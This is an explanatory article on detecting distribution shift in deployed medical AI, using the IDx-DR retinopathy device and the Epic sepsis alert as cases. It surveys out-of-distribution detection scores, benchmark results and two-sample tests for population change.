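# Detecting distribution shift in deployed models and enforcing situation-specific authorisation

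## Approvals with limits, and data that change

Machine-learning software learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train or test the software, called its reference data, and the data it receives in use. Shift matters in medicine because regulators approve a product on evidence from certain patients, examined with certain equipment, and limit the approval to match. An approval that holds only for stated patients, settings, equipment, users or tasks is a situation-specific authorisation, and the uses it covers are its authorised scope. Software that can detect a shift may still be unable to keep a product within that scope, as a device for eye screening shows.

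Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is a common cause of blindness that early screening can prevent. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects the disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor reading them. A primary care clinic worker, who may never have photographed an eye, takes two pictures of each eye. The pictures go to a server, which returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or image quality insufficient. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, now sells the product as LumineticsCore.

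The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, the agency's public account of its decision, states the intended use in two sentences. They cover adults with diagnosed diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and they specify one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA wrote only "adults", but the trial enrolled people aged 22 and over, and the manufacturer's current label, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, sets the minimum age at 22. A 19-year-old therefore falls inside the FDA's wording on a plain reading and outside the company's. Unlike the FDA's two sentences, the current label also excludes patients who are pregnant, who report blurred vision or floaters, or who have had retinal surgery, retinal laser treatment or injections into the eye.

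The FDA cleared version 2.3 of the software in June 2022 with the same indications, and 510k Database, an index of FDA clearances, lists no later clearance for the company. According to the clearance file, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested the new version on participants from the original trial, and the analysis requires no information other than the photographs. The analysis does not use age, pregnancy or earlier diagnoses, so it cannot distinguish a patient the label covers from one it excludes unless the difference shows in the picture.

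### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes, and these grades were the reference standard. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the full FDA summary, gives the counts for the 819 participants who had both a grade and a result from the device.

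| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Device: detected | 173 | 65 |
| Device: not detected | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (173 of 198, or 87.4%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears (556 of 621, or 89.5%). Both figures take the patient's true state as given, but a clinician knows only the test result. She therefore needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease (173 of 238, or 72.7%), and the negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who do not have it (556 of 581, or 95.7%).

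Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If π is the share of patients who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Nearly a quarter of the trial's participants had more than mild retinopathy, partly because the company deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar for a portion of the study. Put the same sensitivity and specificity into a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, and the positive predictive value drops to about 31%. More than two in three positive results would then be false alarms, with exactly the same software. (The negative predictive value would rise above 99%.)

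The count of 819 also excludes two groups of participants. Thirty-five had no completed grading, and if all of them had had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the 85% threshold that the trial had to meet. For another 38, the device returned "insufficient quality", a form of abstention in which the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Ten of those 38 had the disease, about the same rate as among everyone else, so an abstention doesn't suggest that a patient is healthy. The label requires an immediate retest or a referral after this result.

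### Four ways for data to shift

Let x be the input (for LumineticsCore, the photographs) and y the outcome (disease or no disease). Let P₀ be the distribution in the reference data and P₁ the distribution in use. A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y). The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical software degrades, gives the definitions in this form.

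In *covariate shift* the inputs change in frequency while their relation to the outcome stays the same:

P₀(x) ≠ P₁(x), but P₀(y|x) = P₁(y|x).

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients that a hospital then uses on younger ones, where the same diagnostic logic applies to both groups. Accuracy may or may not suffer. If the kind of input on which the model makes most of its mistakes becomes more common, the error rate rises even though the diagnostic logic has not changed.

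*Label shift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same:

P₀(y) ≠ P₁(y), but P₀(x|y) = P₁(x|y).

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses seasonal influenza as an example of label shift. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on P(x|y), so pure label shift leaves both unchanged but changes the predictive values, as in the 5% clinic above. It also makes the model's predicted risks inaccurate. Guan and colleagues describe a model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of sepsis rise by a factor of 2.25 (from 1:9 to 1:4 at the base rate), so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% has an actual risk of about 49%.

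*Concept drift* means that the relation between input and outcome changes:

P₀(y|x) ≠ P₁(y|x).

The textbook version of concept drift also holds P(x) fixed, though in practice the inputs often change at the same time. (Label shift alters P(y|x) too, but only through the base rate, and the name "concept drift" is best kept for cases where the link between x and y has itself changed.) Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, describe a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and was trained on data from before vaccination. After mass vaccination it would dangerously overestimate the risk, because two patients with identical scans, one from each period, have different prospects. Huang and colleagues call this "data shift", but its type depends partly on what the developers chose to record. If the model's inputs leave out vaccination,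 P(y|x) has changed and the case is concept drift. If x includes vaccination status and there are enough vaccinated patients to learn from, the same event is covariate shift.

*Subgroup shift* happens when a group already present in the reference data becomes more or less common. With g for the group,

P(x) = Σ P(g) P(x|g), where P₀(g) ≠ P₁(g) but P(x|g) stays the same.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, give the example of a retinopathy product that its makers validate on a mixed population but that is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer imaging, or in districts where one ethnic group predominates. Each photograph still resembles some photograph in the reference data, so no single input looks unusual, and only the proportions have changed. That change can greatly affect performance. In a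 demonstration model that Koch and colleagues trained, sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups. If half the diseased patients came from a group with the lower figure and half from a group with the higher one, overall sensitivity would be about 0.65. If the first group grew to nine tenths of the diseased patients, overall sensitivity would fall to about 0.53 without any change to the software.

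### The sepsis alert of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, to warn staff of it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts after COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients. They write that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". One of them chaired the committee that decommissioned the model.

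The letter describes two of the shifts defined above. The patient population changed, which is a change in P(x), and fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before, which is a change in P(y|x). The letter has become a standard example of distribution shift causing a model to fail, and it probably is one, but the figures published later that year support a narrower claim.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the same Epic model in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the model generated alerts for 9% of inpatients a day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after, the figure was 21% (1,363 of 6,634). The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, which is consistent with the nurses' complaints that had led Michigan to pause the system.

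Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were accurate. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good sepsis model should produce more alerts for sicker patients. Their figures imply that if the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while healthier patients went home, the share of patients with alerts would still have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise comes from 410 additional alerts a day, and nobody counted how many of those patients had sepsis. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infection, which may not suit a patient with a virus. Michigan may well have been right to switch the system off. But the count shows only that the patient population changed and the load on staff grew, so a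 loss of accuracy remains a plausible inference.

Most shifts are less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Someone monitoring only the patients would miss several of their examples. A routine update to a records system can redefine a variable. A hospital that buys rural practices acquires rural patients. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in to be tested for it.

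### Unusual, changed, less accurate, unauthorised

People who talk about monitoring a deployed model may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers need different information.

A system can try to judge whether a single input, such as a photograph, is unusual by comparing it with the reference data. An input unlike anything in the reference data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Guan and colleagues treat OOD inputs separately from the four shifts because a single one can cause a sudden, severe error even if the population as a whole has not changed.

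*Has the population changed?* That takes a batch of inputs, since a change in proportions is invisible in any one of them.

*Is the model less accurate?* Answering this requires the true outcomes, or an assumption strong enough to replace them. Dolin and colleagues insist on testing it separately from the previous question. The null hypothesis of their shift test is P₀ = P₁. The null hypothesis of their performance test is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ and M₁ are a chosen measure, such as accuracy, before and after deployment, and τ is the largest clinically acceptable drop. The two tests can easily disagree. In the IDx-DR trial, specificity was higher among participants over 65, so a clinic whose diabetic patients grew older might show a clear population shift together with fewer false alarms. Conversely, after vaccination, the COVID-19 model could predict worse outcomes than patients go on to have,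 even though their scans look ordinary.

Deciding whether a use is authorised requires the product's label and facts about the patient, the operator and the equipment, some of which are not in the model's input. Koch and colleagues propose that a manufacturer respond to a detected shift by investigating, among other things, whether clinics are violating the product's intended use. A shift is a sensible reason to start that investigation, but it does not by itself establish whether they are.

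The gap between the first question and the last is widest for individual patients. Take the trial's participants as the reference data and the current label as the authorised scope:

| | Inside the label | Outside the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A 59-year-old with type 2 diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, photographed with the NW400 | The same patient, except that a specialist diagnosed retinopathy two years ago |
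| **Unfamiliar** | A 90-year-old with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, photographed with the NW400 | A ten-year-old, photographed with a different camera |

The patient at top right will probably pass any test of familiarity, because the trial included 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, and known disease looks much like undiscovered disease in a photograph. But the trial excluded people whom doctors had already diagnosed and perhaps treated, so its sensitivity of 87% was not measured in this patient's group. A result of "not detected" could falsely reassure someone who should be under a specialist's care.

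The 90-year-old is the reverse case, because the label has no upper age limit but the oldest participant in the trial was 84. The label also fully covers Asian patients, who made up 1.6% of participants. Limited evidence about a group is a good reason for caution, but software that refused every patient unlike the trial's participants would turn away people whom the approval covers.

Camera limits show the difference between distribution shift and authorisation even more clearly, because each product's approval sets its own. The FDA's *Indications for Use* for EyeArt, a rival retinopathy system for a similar group of patients, permits two Canon cameras as well as the Topcon NW400. A photograph from a Canon CR-2 AF can therefore be within EyeArt's label but outside LumineticsCore's, and comparing its pixels with reference data would not reveal this.

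## Checking whether a single input is unfamiliar

A familiarity check can stop software from returning a diagnosis for a picture of the wrong organ, but it cannot determine what a product's label covers. Guan and colleagues define an anomalous input as one outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that the distribution gives inputs like it no probability. Manufacturers cannot apply this definition directly because they have a finite collection of pictures, every new picture differs from all of them in some way, and nobody knows where the support ends. Detectors instead use a single number that should be high for unfamiliar inputs and low for familiar ones.

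Take a classifier that sorts retinal photographs into disease and no disease. Most of its layers turn the photograph x into a list of numbers, its features, written e(x). The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x)).

An OOD detector computes a score u(x) from the logits, the features or the photograph, and compares it with a threshold t. If u(x) ≤ t, the software gives its usual output. Otherwise it abstains. Many detectors are "post-hoc", meaning that developers add them to a finished model without retraining it. This suits a device whose diagnostic model a regulator has already assessed.

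### Five scores

All the scores here rise as an input becomes more unusual, so some have the opposite sign from the published version. The simplest uses only the highest class probability:

u(x) = 1 − max p_k(x).

One way to check an input is to look at the classifier's highest class probability, which should be low when the input fits none of the classes well, because the classifier should spread its probability over several of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this *maximum softmax probability* as a baseline in 2016. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) still count it among the most competitive methods, although their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticises the whole field. Its weakness is that the probabilities must add up to one over the classes the developer chose, so a two-class eye model shown a photograph of a cat has to divide all its probability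 between disease and no disease.

The *energy score* uses all the logits:

u(x) = −T × log Σ exp(f_k(x)/T),

where T is a constant, often 1. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 10 and 8, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The energies are −2.1 and −10.1. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits overall, the energy score keeps that information and softmax throws it away.

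*Mahalanobis distance* works on the features. The developer computes the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

u(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The matrix makes the distance relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a picture 3 units from the average scores 9/4 = 2.25 in the first direction and 9/0.25 = 36 in the second.

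This assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cluster. *Nearest-neighbour distance*, which doesn't need that assumption, scales every feature list to length one and measures the distance from the new input to its k-th closest neighbour in the training data. The device therefore has to store the features of its reference data and search them.

The last family of methods does not use the classifier. A generative model trained on familiar pictures estimates the probability density p(x), and the score is −log p(x). A related method compresses the picture, rebuilds it as x̂ and uses the *reconstruction error* ‖x − x̂‖² as the score, because a network trained only on pictures of retinas is expected to rebuild anything else badly.

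### Setting the threshold

The developer usually has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs that the device will meet. A conformal p-value gets around this by setting the threshold from familiar inputs alone. The developer holds back n of them, which play no part in training the model or fitting the score, and computes their scores u₁, …, u_n. For a new input x,

p(x) = (1 + number of held-back inputs with uᵢ ≥ u(x)) / (n + 1).

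If 19 of 999 held-back photographs score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. A device that abstains whenever p ≤ 0.05 would abstain on the new photograph.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-back ones (strictly, if all n + 1 are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally probable), its score is equally likely to take any rank among them. Therefore P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α for any model, score or data distribution. At α = 0.05, a familiar input has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm.

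This guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across familiar patients. It does not ensure that the device will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs, since even a score drawn at random would satisfy it. The false-alarm rate can also be much higher for some familiar patients than for others. If half of a group making up 4% of patients raised false alarms, along with about 3% of everyone else, the overall rate would still be 5%. The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of familiar patients changes, because the held-back inputs do not represent the new mix.

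### Wrong organ or new scanner

To measure how often a detector catches unfamiliar inputs, experimenters have to test it on inputs they know to be unfamiliar. They usually summarise the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. It is usually given as a percentage, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. A value below 50 means that the detector tends to give unfamiliar inputs lower scores than familiar ones, rating them as more normal.

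The other common figure is the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, which has two meanings. In one, the experimenter sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and counts the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and Li and colleagues instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and count the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. Lower is better in both cases, but the two numbers are not interchangeable.

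In *OpenMIBOOD*, the broadest medical comparison, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc methods on 14 datasets. They built three classifiers: one separates normal brain MRI scans from those of people with Alzheimer's disease, one recognises dividing cells in tissue slides, and one identifies the instrument visible in videos of gallbladder surgery. They then gave each classifier inputs that differed slightly or grossly from its training data. The table gives the AUROC for some of these tests.

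| Score | Heart MRI instead of brain | Bowel polyps instead of gallbladder surgery | New brain scanner | New slide scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77 | 28 | 55 | 53 |
| Energy | 64 | 27 | 48 | 54 |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 100 | 40 | 93 | 59 |
| Nearest neighbour | 100 | 31 | 98 | 58 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The feature-based scores easily detected heart scans shown in place of brain scans, although the collection held only 30 heart scans. The two scores built on the classifier's outputs missed many of them. Four of the five scores failed on the bowel images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the surgical classifier put these images in its "no instrument" class with higher scores than it gave to real gallbladder footage. The label is usually correct, since only ten of the thousand images contain an instrument, but it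 doesn't reveal that the camera is in the wrong organ.

The difference between the two scanner columns is harder to dismiss. Nearest-neighbour distance picked out brain scans made on a new machine almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on slides from new slide scanners. A manufacturer can't assume that a good result for "a new scanner" on one product will hold for another.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Mahalanobis distance over all layers, even though it looks like the best method. First, developers have to weight the layers using examples of unfamiliar data, and in this benchmark those examples came from some of the same datasets as the test images. Second, the method draws on early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it is much better at detecting a change of equipment than a change of medical content. Its AUROC was 72 on slides of a different human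 cancer, prepared and scanned in the same laboratory as the training slides. It was 99 when the tumour came from another species and the scanner also changed, and 46 for thin surgical smoke. The method might therefore be useful for detecting images from the wrong camera, but it would be a poor safeguard against diseases absent from the model's training data.

Results on everyday photographs are a bad guide to choosing a score. On ImageNet, a large collection of such photographs, maximum softmax probability averaged 76 on the harder unfamiliar sets and last-layer Mahalanobis distance averaged 55. On medical sets of similar difficulty, softmax probability averaged 53 and Mahalanobis distance 79. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which would make their features cluster more tidily, but they do not establish the cause.

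*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) shows the same gap between gross and slight differences. It reports 99% accuracy for a check that tells brain MRI scans from photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The test used 50 MRI scans and 50 other images, and the reported figures imply that the check wrongly rejected one MRI scan and missed none of the other images. A true miss rate of about 6% could still produce zero misses in 50, and the test included no brain CT scans, ultrasound or damaged MRI slices.

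*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) compares three methods for tissue slides. The best reached an AUROC above 99.9 on the most distant set of slides. On one set of endometrial cancer slides and one of melanoma slides, its AUROC was about 94, but its FPR95 was 38% and 34% respectively. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a method makes many errors at the threshold a clinic would want.

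The result closest to eye screening is in *PROTON* (2026), which tests models that match retinal images to medical descriptions. When the kind of image changed but the conditions shown did not, a standard confidence score had an AUROC of 42. The models gave confident outputs for ultra-widefield images, which show far more of the retina than ordinary images do. PROTON's method, which also measures distance in the features, raised the AUROC to 66 and reached 85 for grossly different inputs.

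Slight changes in everyday photographs are no easier to detect. According to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), most post-hoc detectors scored between 54 and 59 on pictures similar to the ImageNet training data, and about 75 on less similar ones.

### When one input in fifty is unfamiliar

A detector that performs well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms when few inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 inputs to a device, 2% of them are OOD, and the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs but wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. It would flag 190 OOD inputs and 490 familiar ones, so about 72% of its alarms would be false.

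| | OOD | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Accepted | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or 28%, are correct. This is the positive predictive value again, with "unfamiliar" in place of "diseased". The check is still useful because it cuts the share of OOD inputs among those the device accepts from 2% to about 0.1%. However, staff have to deal with 680 cases, most of them ordinary patients. If the developer could cut the false-alarm rate to 1% without losing any detections, two thirds of the alarms would be correct, but making the alarm threshold stricter normally lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

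Published detectors are often much worse than this one. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour distance flags 14% of familiar scans at the threshold that catches 95% of scans from the new brain scanner. (Their written definition of the rate fits the other convention, but their values for individual sets of brain scans are multiples of 1/181, and they had 181 familiar test scans.) In the clinic above, 14% would mean about 1,350 false alarms for 190 true ones. With maximum softmax probability the rate is 87%, so about 2% of the alarms would be right. Because 2% of all inputs are OOD anyway, an alarm would carry almost no information.

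A test set can contain a different mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs from the one a model meets in use. In OpenMIBOOD, the average unfamiliar set is 3 to 59 times as large as the familiar one, depending on the benchmark. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that in clinics, familiar inputs are common and unfamiliar ones are rare. AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so it doesn't reveal the difference.

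### High confidence far from the data

A classifier learns boundaries between the classes in its training data. Training does not force its probabilities towards 50:50 as an input moves away from that data. An input far from every training example may also be far from every boundary, so the classifier may assign it to one class with high probability.

Gutbrod and colleagues trained a surgical classifier to recognise instruments, including one called a grasper. When it labelled a picture "grasper", its average probability was 79% for familiar pictures but 94% for pictures of robotic instruments operating on pigs, which were absent from its training data. The features of the robotic instruments lay mostly near the grasper cluster. Output-based scores had an average AUROC of 34 on these pictures, so a confidence threshold would have rejected real graspers before it rejected the robotic instruments.

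Generative models once looked promising for this check because they estimate directly how probable an input is, but they can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) showed that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

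Part of the explanation is that density can be highest where there are hardly any data. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the density peaks where all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units (the square root of 1,000) from that point. An input of all zeros would therefore get the highest possible likelihood despite resembling nothing in the sample. Similarly, an image model can assign a high likelihood to a smooth, low-contrast picture that is unlike its training images.

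Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Judging whether x is foreign requires the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator, so improving a model of familiar data can make it a worse detector. In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 86, because it treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual even though the unfamiliar data are mostly positive. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero reaches 92, because it gives higher density to lower numbers.

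### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think that no refinement of feature-based or output-based scores will make them measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and output-based scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which known class to choose.

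One of their experiments shows why distance in the features can fail. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 54. To measure how well any linear score on the features could do, they also trained a separate classifier on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no real detector has. Even with features from the largest model they tried, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of photographs.

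Output-based scores can flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar and accept unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier can reasonably divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 60. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

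They go on to test the popular remedies:

- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of foreign images improves detection of similar images, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain the model's parameters are. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whereas foreign inputs don't go away.
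- An extra class for "anything else" works only if its examples resemble what turns up later. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a model that knew keyboards and porcupines correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves a limit on methods trained only on familiar inputs. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no such method can be guaranteed to come close to the best available detector for every possible kind of unfamiliar input, even with unlimited training data. For example, a blurred photograph from an approved camera may look just like a sharp one from an unapproved camera. Whether it is better to reject such an image depends on how often each case occurs, and familiar data contain no information about how often the second occurs.

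Fang and colleagues proved further impossibility results for some cases without overlap, and also found conditions under which learning succeeds. It succeeds, for example, when the two kinds of input never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family of candidate detectors includes one for every possible boundary between them. Digital images of a fixed size form a finite set, though an extremely large one. The theorems rule out a detector that works against all foreign inputs, but one that works against a restricted range of them may still be possible.

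Medical devices may often need only the restricted kind. Many of the errors a hospital wants to catch are foreseeable, such as the wrong organ, the wrong type of scan or a photograph uploaded by mistake, so a developer can collect examples and train a classifier on them. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work when its examples are representative. They give automated driving as an example of a setting where it can't, since each foreign input may be new. They also concede that pre-training on many classes generally helps.

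Defenders of using confidence can also dispute what a detector is for. Flagging an ambiguous but familiar scan is a mistake if the aim is to find foreign data, but a person should perhaps look at that scan anyway if the aim is to avoid wrong diagnoses. Confidence can also carry some information about equipment. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival, reports that differences in X-ray exposure time and tube current systematically changed the model's output confidence. This defence of confidence is weakest for inputs like the robotic instruments, where the model is both wrong and confident.

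Researchers disagree most sharply about inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. Li and colleagues would usually prefer a model that copes with images from another hospital to one that merely flags them. Gutbrod and colleagues answer that medical training data are often scarce or restricted for privacy reasons, so building such a model may not be feasible and detecting the new scanner may be more useful. Their argument is stronger when nobody has measured the model's accuracy on the new equipment. Once that accuracy has been measured and found adequate, flagging the images as unfamiliar mostly wastes time. Koch and colleagues point out that, in either case, a detector that judges one image at a time cannot detect a subgroup shift.

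## Testing whether the patient population has changed

To detect a subgroup shift, a manufacturer has to compare a batch of recent photographs with a batch from the reference data and work out whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

### From two batches to an alarm

The null hypothesis is that the patient population has not changed, P₀ = P₁. The manufacturer chooses a test statistic T, a number that grows as the batches become less alike. Two batches from the same clinic always differ a little, so the manufacturer needs a threshold for T above which it rejects the null hypothesis.

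A permutation test uses the data to set the threshold. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the manufacturer can pool the photographs, shuffle them into two groups of the original sizes and compute T again. If b out of 999 shuffles give a T at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. Raising the alarm when p ≤ 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% of tests.

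Power is the chance that a test raises an alarm when a change is real. For a single measurement with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, detecting a shift of δ standard deviations in the average with 80% power requires about 16/δ² observations in each batch. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, detecting a six-year rise in the average requires about 64 patients per batch, and detecting a rise of 1.2 years requires about 1,600.

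A photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and Dolin and colleagues warn that statistical power can drop as the number of dimensions grows. Most methods therefore reduce each photograph to a few features, or to the model's outputs, before making comparisons.

### Three tests for images

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* compares one number at a time, such as the predicted probability of disease. Let F₀(s) be the share of reference photographs that score s or less, and F₁(s) the same share for the new ones. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

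D = max over s of |F₀(s) − F₁(s)|.

If 60% of the reference photographs score below 0.2 but only 45% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.15. With 500 photographs in each batch, the 5% threshold is about 0.086, so this gap would trigger the alarm.

A model with many outputs or features needs one KS test for each, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. For a model that sorts retinopathy into five grades, each test must reach p ≤ 0.01, which raises the threshold for the KS statistic to about 0.103. For 512 features, the threshold would be about 0.141. The correction limits false alarms, but the tests may then miss a slight change across many features.

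*Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)* compares all the features together. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. With x and x′ from the old batch and y and y′ from the new one,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If old photographs have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, new ones 0.62 to each other, and old ones 0.55 to new ones, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. When the two distributions match, the three averages differ only by chance, so MMD² is close to zero. A poorly chosen kernel can make real differences hard to find.

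In the *classifier test*, the manufacturer trains a network on part of both batches to tell old photographs from new ones, then tests it on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the network can only guess. Koch and colleagues take the network's average logit on the held-out old photographs, subtract its average on the held-out new ones, and set the threshold by permutation. The test needs no diagnoses, but it uses up some of the new photographs for training. A KS test on the device's own outputs can use all of them.

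### 130,486 retinal photographs

Koch and colleagues compared the three approaches in 2024 on 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They kept only images that graders had judged interpretable and that came with a retinopathy grade and the patient's sex and ethnicity. For each simulated shift, the new batch contained only one kind of patient or image. The table shows how many images the classifier test needed from each batch, listing training images before test images.

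| New batch contains only | Share of training data | Classifier test: images from each batch | Detection rate | MMD and KS tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to grade | 0% | 100 + 50 | 100% | Both 100%; MMD needed 200 test images |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 10% | 500 + 500 | 100% | About as good |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 40% | 500 + 500 | 100% | MMD clearly worse |
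| White patients | 11% | 100 + 500 | 100% | MMD 100% |
| Patients of African descent, or Asian patients | 8%, 6% | 500 + 500 | 100% | MMD 100% |
| Latin American patients | 69% | 2,000 + 500 | Nearly 100% | Neither detected it |
| Women | 60% | 30,000 + 500 | 79% | Neither detected it |

The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% for every method. With 1,000 training and 500 test images, the classifier test detected the quality shift every time when it used a large standard network, and 18% of the time when it used a network with four convolutional layers.

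Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift towards a rare group is easier to detect because it resembles an out-of-distribution shift. The arithmetic of mixtures supports them. If a group makes up a share π of the reference data and all of the new batch, then

P₁ − P₀ = (1 − π)(P_group − P_others).

For White patients, 89% of the difference between them and everyone else is left to detect, compared with 31% for Latin American patients. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining difference, so detecting the shift for Latin American patients takes about eight times as many images if both groups differ equally from everyone else.

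The same factor limits the harm, because a group that supplies most of the reference data also largely determines the model's overall accuracy. Accuracy at a clinic that sees only that group therefore can't be far from the overall figure. In the demonstration model, sensitivity for referable disease (moderate retinopathy or worse) was about two thirds both for Latin American patients and overall. Sensitivity and specificity were the same for women as for men to two decimal places. The shift that took 30,000 training images to detect would have made almost no difference to referrals.

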